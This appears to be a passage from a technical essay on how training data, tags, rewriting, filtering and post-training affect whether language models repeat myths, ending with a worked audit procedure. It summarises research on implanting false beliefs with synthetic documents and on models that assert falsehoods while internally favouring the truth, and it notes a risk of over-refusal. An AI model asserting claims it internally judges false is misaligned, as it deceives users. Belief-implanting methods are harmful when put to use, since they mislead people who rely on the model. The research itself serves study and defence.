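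Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same average score of 56.7. The score therefore depended on which documents were grouped together, not on what the domain names mean. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may organise the text better without learning which sources are good. Only the first would be likely to help against myths.

Tags also let a developer steer the trained model by putting a web address in the prompt. On a common-sense test without worked examples in the prompt, the tagged model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 with that of 4chan. For myths, this steering may be more useful than the faster training. In the example of 100 documents from the first section, a reference work's address would act like a dry opening and make the false answer unlikely. Without an address,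 the false answer would still be more likely, because the last part of training is untagged and contains the documents in their original proportions. Someone who asks a plain question therefore gets no benefit unless the developer adds a reputable address to the prompt or uses post-training to make the model answer like a reputable source by default. Gao and colleagues did not study how tags and post-training interact.

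### Which tags help?

Later results on tags are mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. A model given each page's full web address needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard model. Quality scores from 0 to 5 and labels for topic and format did not speed up training, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the benefit. The researchers also failed to reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' recipe, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

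Adding addresses raised the average over nine tasks from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 without examples. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation from experiments with artificial languages. Models trained with tags were worse at identifying the kind of text they were continuing when the prompt was short, but caught up when it was longer. That is a drawback for an assistant, since many people ask about a myth in a single line.

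*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, suggests that the earlier quality scores failed because they were too coarse. It used the same scores to one decimal place instead of rounding them to whole numbers. These finer scores reduced the amount of training text needed by as much as web addresses did, and detailed topic labels reduced it by about half as much. Combining addresses with the finer scores helped early in training, but the advantage disappeared by the end.

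Neither study included TruthfulQA or another test of misconceptions among its nine tasks, and neither used vote counts as tags. Vote counts are fine-grained, and many forum dumps already contain them, so they would be easy to try. They would show the model which posts were popular, but the model would have to learn from the rest of the corpus whether popular posts were more accurate.

Tags could also make a reference work's rare mistakes more harmful. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, when the random-string tags were highly consistent, the model took up a wrong definition from the usually reliable source more than a right one from the usually unreliable source. Definitions from the unreliable source still affected the model, making it slightly worse at answering questions than it was with no definitions at all.

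### Rewriting web pages

In a rewriting pipeline, a language model rewrites web pages or forum threads, for example as cleaner prose or as questions with answers, and the developer trains on the new versions. *Olmo 3* uses one such dataset, Reddit To Flashcards, in midtraining, a short stage on selected text between pretraining and post-training. The developers used 5.9 billion of the dataset's 21.6 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers. That is 5.9% of the stage's 100 billion tokens, about twice Reddit's share of Dolma. The average document has only 58 tokens, so a typical flashcard has little room for doubts, exceptions or a second opinion.

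A faithful rewrite removes typos, menus and insults but keeps the document's claims. In the example of 100 documents, suppose a developer faithfully rewrites all 65 forum documents in reference-style prose. The overall probability of the false answer stays at 0.60, but its probability after a reference-style opening rises from 0.14 to 0.60, because the model can no longer use style to tell the two groups apart. If the developer rewrites only half of the forum documents, the probability after a reference-style opening rises to about 0.48.

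The effect could be larger still, because models tend to favour the formal version when two documents disagree. In *Believe It or Not*, a language model revised the synthetic documents used to implant false claims. Claims took hold much better when the revisions stated them more clearly and directly, which is much the same change a rewriter makes when it turns a rambling post into a crisp statement. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened some of the claims a little, while adding or removing respected people and institutions made no clear difference.

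A rewriter can also correct the claim. If a share *f* of the documents is false, the rewriter corrects a fraction *c* of those, and it turns a fraction *d* of the true ones false, the new false share is

*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)*d*.

With *f* = 0.60, *c* = 0.50 and *d* = 0.05, the false share falls to 0.32. But the rewriter learned from the web too, so it may be least likely to correct the myths that are most common there. If *c* is only 0.10, the false share falls to just 0.56. A rewriter can use corrections from the replies if it sees the whole thread instead of a single comment. Developers can estimate *c* and *d* by labelling a sample of claims before and after rewriting, but not from the trained model's benchmark score.

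### Filtering by fact

A fact-based filter checks what a document claims and removes it if the claim is false. Suppose it catches 80% of the documents that support a myth and wrongly removes 10% of those that oppose it. With the 31% support ratio for vaccines and autism in Dolma, the false share falls to

0.31 × 0.20 / (0.31 × 0.20 + 0.69 × 0.90) ≈ 9%.

The filter has to distinguish pages that support a claim from pages that oppose it, because a page that debunks a myth contains the same keywords as one that promotes it. Removing every page that mentions both vaccines and autism would remove both sides equally and leave the support ratio unchanged. Debunking pages are worth keeping, particularly those that state and deny the claim in the same sentence. *Negation Neglect* found that this wording worked much better than separate warnings.

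Checking every document takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to write a topic of two or three words for each document, which took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Judging every claim on a page would presumably take longer. Developers can use less compute by searching for known myths and checking only the matching pages, as Jia and colleagues did in their audit, but this misses myths that aren't on the list and listed myths that are worded unusually.

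### Training on labelled falsehoods

Filtering out false claims also leaves a model with no practice in rejecting them. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose keeping false claims in the training data, labeling them as false and pairing each with a correction. They call this immunization.

Researchers collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and mixed them with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. They then fine-tuned four chat models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture. On average, TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. MMLU scores fell by only half a point. Raising the share of false claims to 20% in one model brought little further benefit and lowered its MMLU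 score by 3.2 points.

Part of the effect carried over to other subjects. After training only on health claims, a model rejected 84% of new false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political ones. Before any such training, the four models had rejected between 42% and 51% of false claims.

The comparison lacks two important controls. All 200 test claims were false, so a model that had learned to call every claim false would get a perfect score. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model might start to refuse legitimate questions. They also compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, not with copies trained only on the ordinary questions and answers, so the false claims may not explain the whole gain. In Joshi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on true answers alone raised TruthfulQA scores even more, although those answers came from TruthfulQA itself.

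Labels on whole documents work much less well. *Believe It or Not* tested a short notice saying that a document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, and a longer one that also listed the false parts. Both reduced models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones. Making the notice more conspicuous didn't help. The single-author paper *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a similar result for computer code. Models wrote insecure code in 76.7% of cases after training on examples with warnings such as "DO NOT USE", compared with 83.3% after the same kind of training without them and 16.7% before training.

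The difference may come from what each method trains the model to predict. In ordinary instruction tuning, the loss covers only the assistant's reply. If Raza and colleagues followed this practice, the false claim was part of the input and the model learned to produce the correction. In a document with a warning at the top, the loss covers every sentence, including the false ones, so the model learns to produce those too, with the warning as mere context.

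*Believe It or Not* found one label that did work. A chat model's instructions listed the false claims, said that they were false, and told the model to pretend otherwise. The model was then trained on conversations in which the assistant asserted the claims. When the instructions were removed after training, the model no longer asserted them. Presumably the instructions had made the false replies easy to predict, so training did little to change the model's answers elsewhere. The approach was less effective when the training data was documents. It also requires someone to identify the false text first, and a developer who can do that could remove it instead.

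### Does post-training change the knowledge or the voice?

Post-training can make a model more truthful without changing how likely each kind of document is to contain the myth. In the example of 100 documents, let *w* be the weight that the model gives to continuing in a forum's voice. The probability of the false answer is

0.85*w* + 0.14(1 − *w*).

With no cue, a base model uses the forum's share of the documents, *w* = 0.65, which gives a probability of 0.60. If post-training makes the reference voice the default and lowers *w* to 0.05, the probability drops to 0.18. A question that presupposes the myth may raise *w* again, because it resembles text by people who believe the myth. At *w* = 0.50, the probability is about 0.50. Changing the voice alone can't bring the probability below 0.14, however strongly post-training favours the reference voice.

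The numbers are illustrative, but they fit Jia and colleagues' finding that post-trained models were about three times as likely to support a medical myth when the question presupposed it. The researchers didn't compare those models with their base versions, so their results don't show how much post-training helped or whether it changed any of the models' knowledge.

Models that give the same answer can differ internally. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained models to assert false facts and measured how strongly each model favoured the true version over the false one, before and after training. All the trained models gave the false version when asked new questions, but some still favoured the true version internally. These models tended to be the most misaligned, while misalignment was lowest in models where the false fact had fully replaced the true one.

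This experiment taught models falsehoods, while post-training is supposed to do the opposite. The experiment still shows why a correct answer is weak evidence that a model's underlying knowledge has changed. A model that denies a myth may only have learned which answer to give, like Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models, which computed both answers before giving one.

Post-training can change knowledge as well. *Believe It or Not* used documents to implant claims in already post-trained models, and the same method could in principle implant corrections. Models learned most of the more plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, which makes the method practical for a short list of harmful myths but not for every error on the web. General instruction tuning is less targeted, and it repaired only part of the damage that training on junk tweets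 did to Xing and colleagues' models.

### A worked check for one claim

A data team can test whether a correction works on a single claim, such as "magnets relieve arthritis". The team first writes true and false versions of the claim, searches the corpus for both in several wordings, and labels a random sample of the matching documents as supporting the false version, opposing it or neither. People should check some of the labels. If 60% of 400 documents that take a side support the false version, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

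The team then repeats the count after filtering, separately for each style of document. These numbers are made up and use the same starting proportions as the 100 documents.

| Style | Before: support / oppose | Support ratio | After: support / oppose | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 220 / 40 | 85% | 54 / 12 | 82% |
| Reference | 20 / 120 | 14% | 18 / 84 | 18% |
| All | 240 / 160 | 60% | 72 / 96 | 43% |

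The filter kept 30% of the supporting documents and 60% of the opposing ones, so the overall ratio improved. Most of the improvement came from removing forum posts. Among reference pages, the ratio got slightly worse because the filter removed a larger share of the accurate pages than of the false ones. A team that looked only at the last row would miss this decline. To check a rewriting pipeline, the team would count the same documents before and after rewriting, grouped by their original style, and look for claims that had been reversed or had lost a caveat.

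Next, the team trains two copies of a small model, one on each version of the corpus, with the same number of tokens and several random seeds. Churina and colleagues define a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false continuation of the same prompt. One way to measure this is the margin

log P(true continuation) − log P(false continuation).

The two continuations should be about equally long, since shorter text tends to get a higher probability. If the model matched the counts exactly, filtering would raise the margin from −0.41 to 0.29 with no cue about style, and lower it from 1.79 to 1.54 after a reference-style opening. Small models may learn too little about a rare claim to show any difference, so the team may need to repeat the test with several claims.

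The last step is to put the claim to the base model and the post-trained one in three ways:

- a direct question, such as "Do magnets relieve arthritis?"
- a presupposing question, such as "How do magnets relieve arthritis?"
- a task that depends on the claim, such as planning a budget for someone with sore joints.

The team should also ask about some treatments that work, since a model that denies everything would otherwise pass. It should give the base model the same questions as text to continue, written in the style of a forum and again in the style of a reference work. If the post-trained model denies the claim but the base model's margin still favours the claim, post-training has probably changed the model's voice more than its knowledge. False answers are then most likely to return in response to the question that presupposes the claim and to the task.

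For some open models, the team can also trace a false answer back to similar text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches all the training data of three OLMo models for passages that match a model's answer word for word. The largest model's data contains 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, midtraining and post-training. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, but it can reveal wordings that the team's first search missed. The team can then add these to its search terms and count again.
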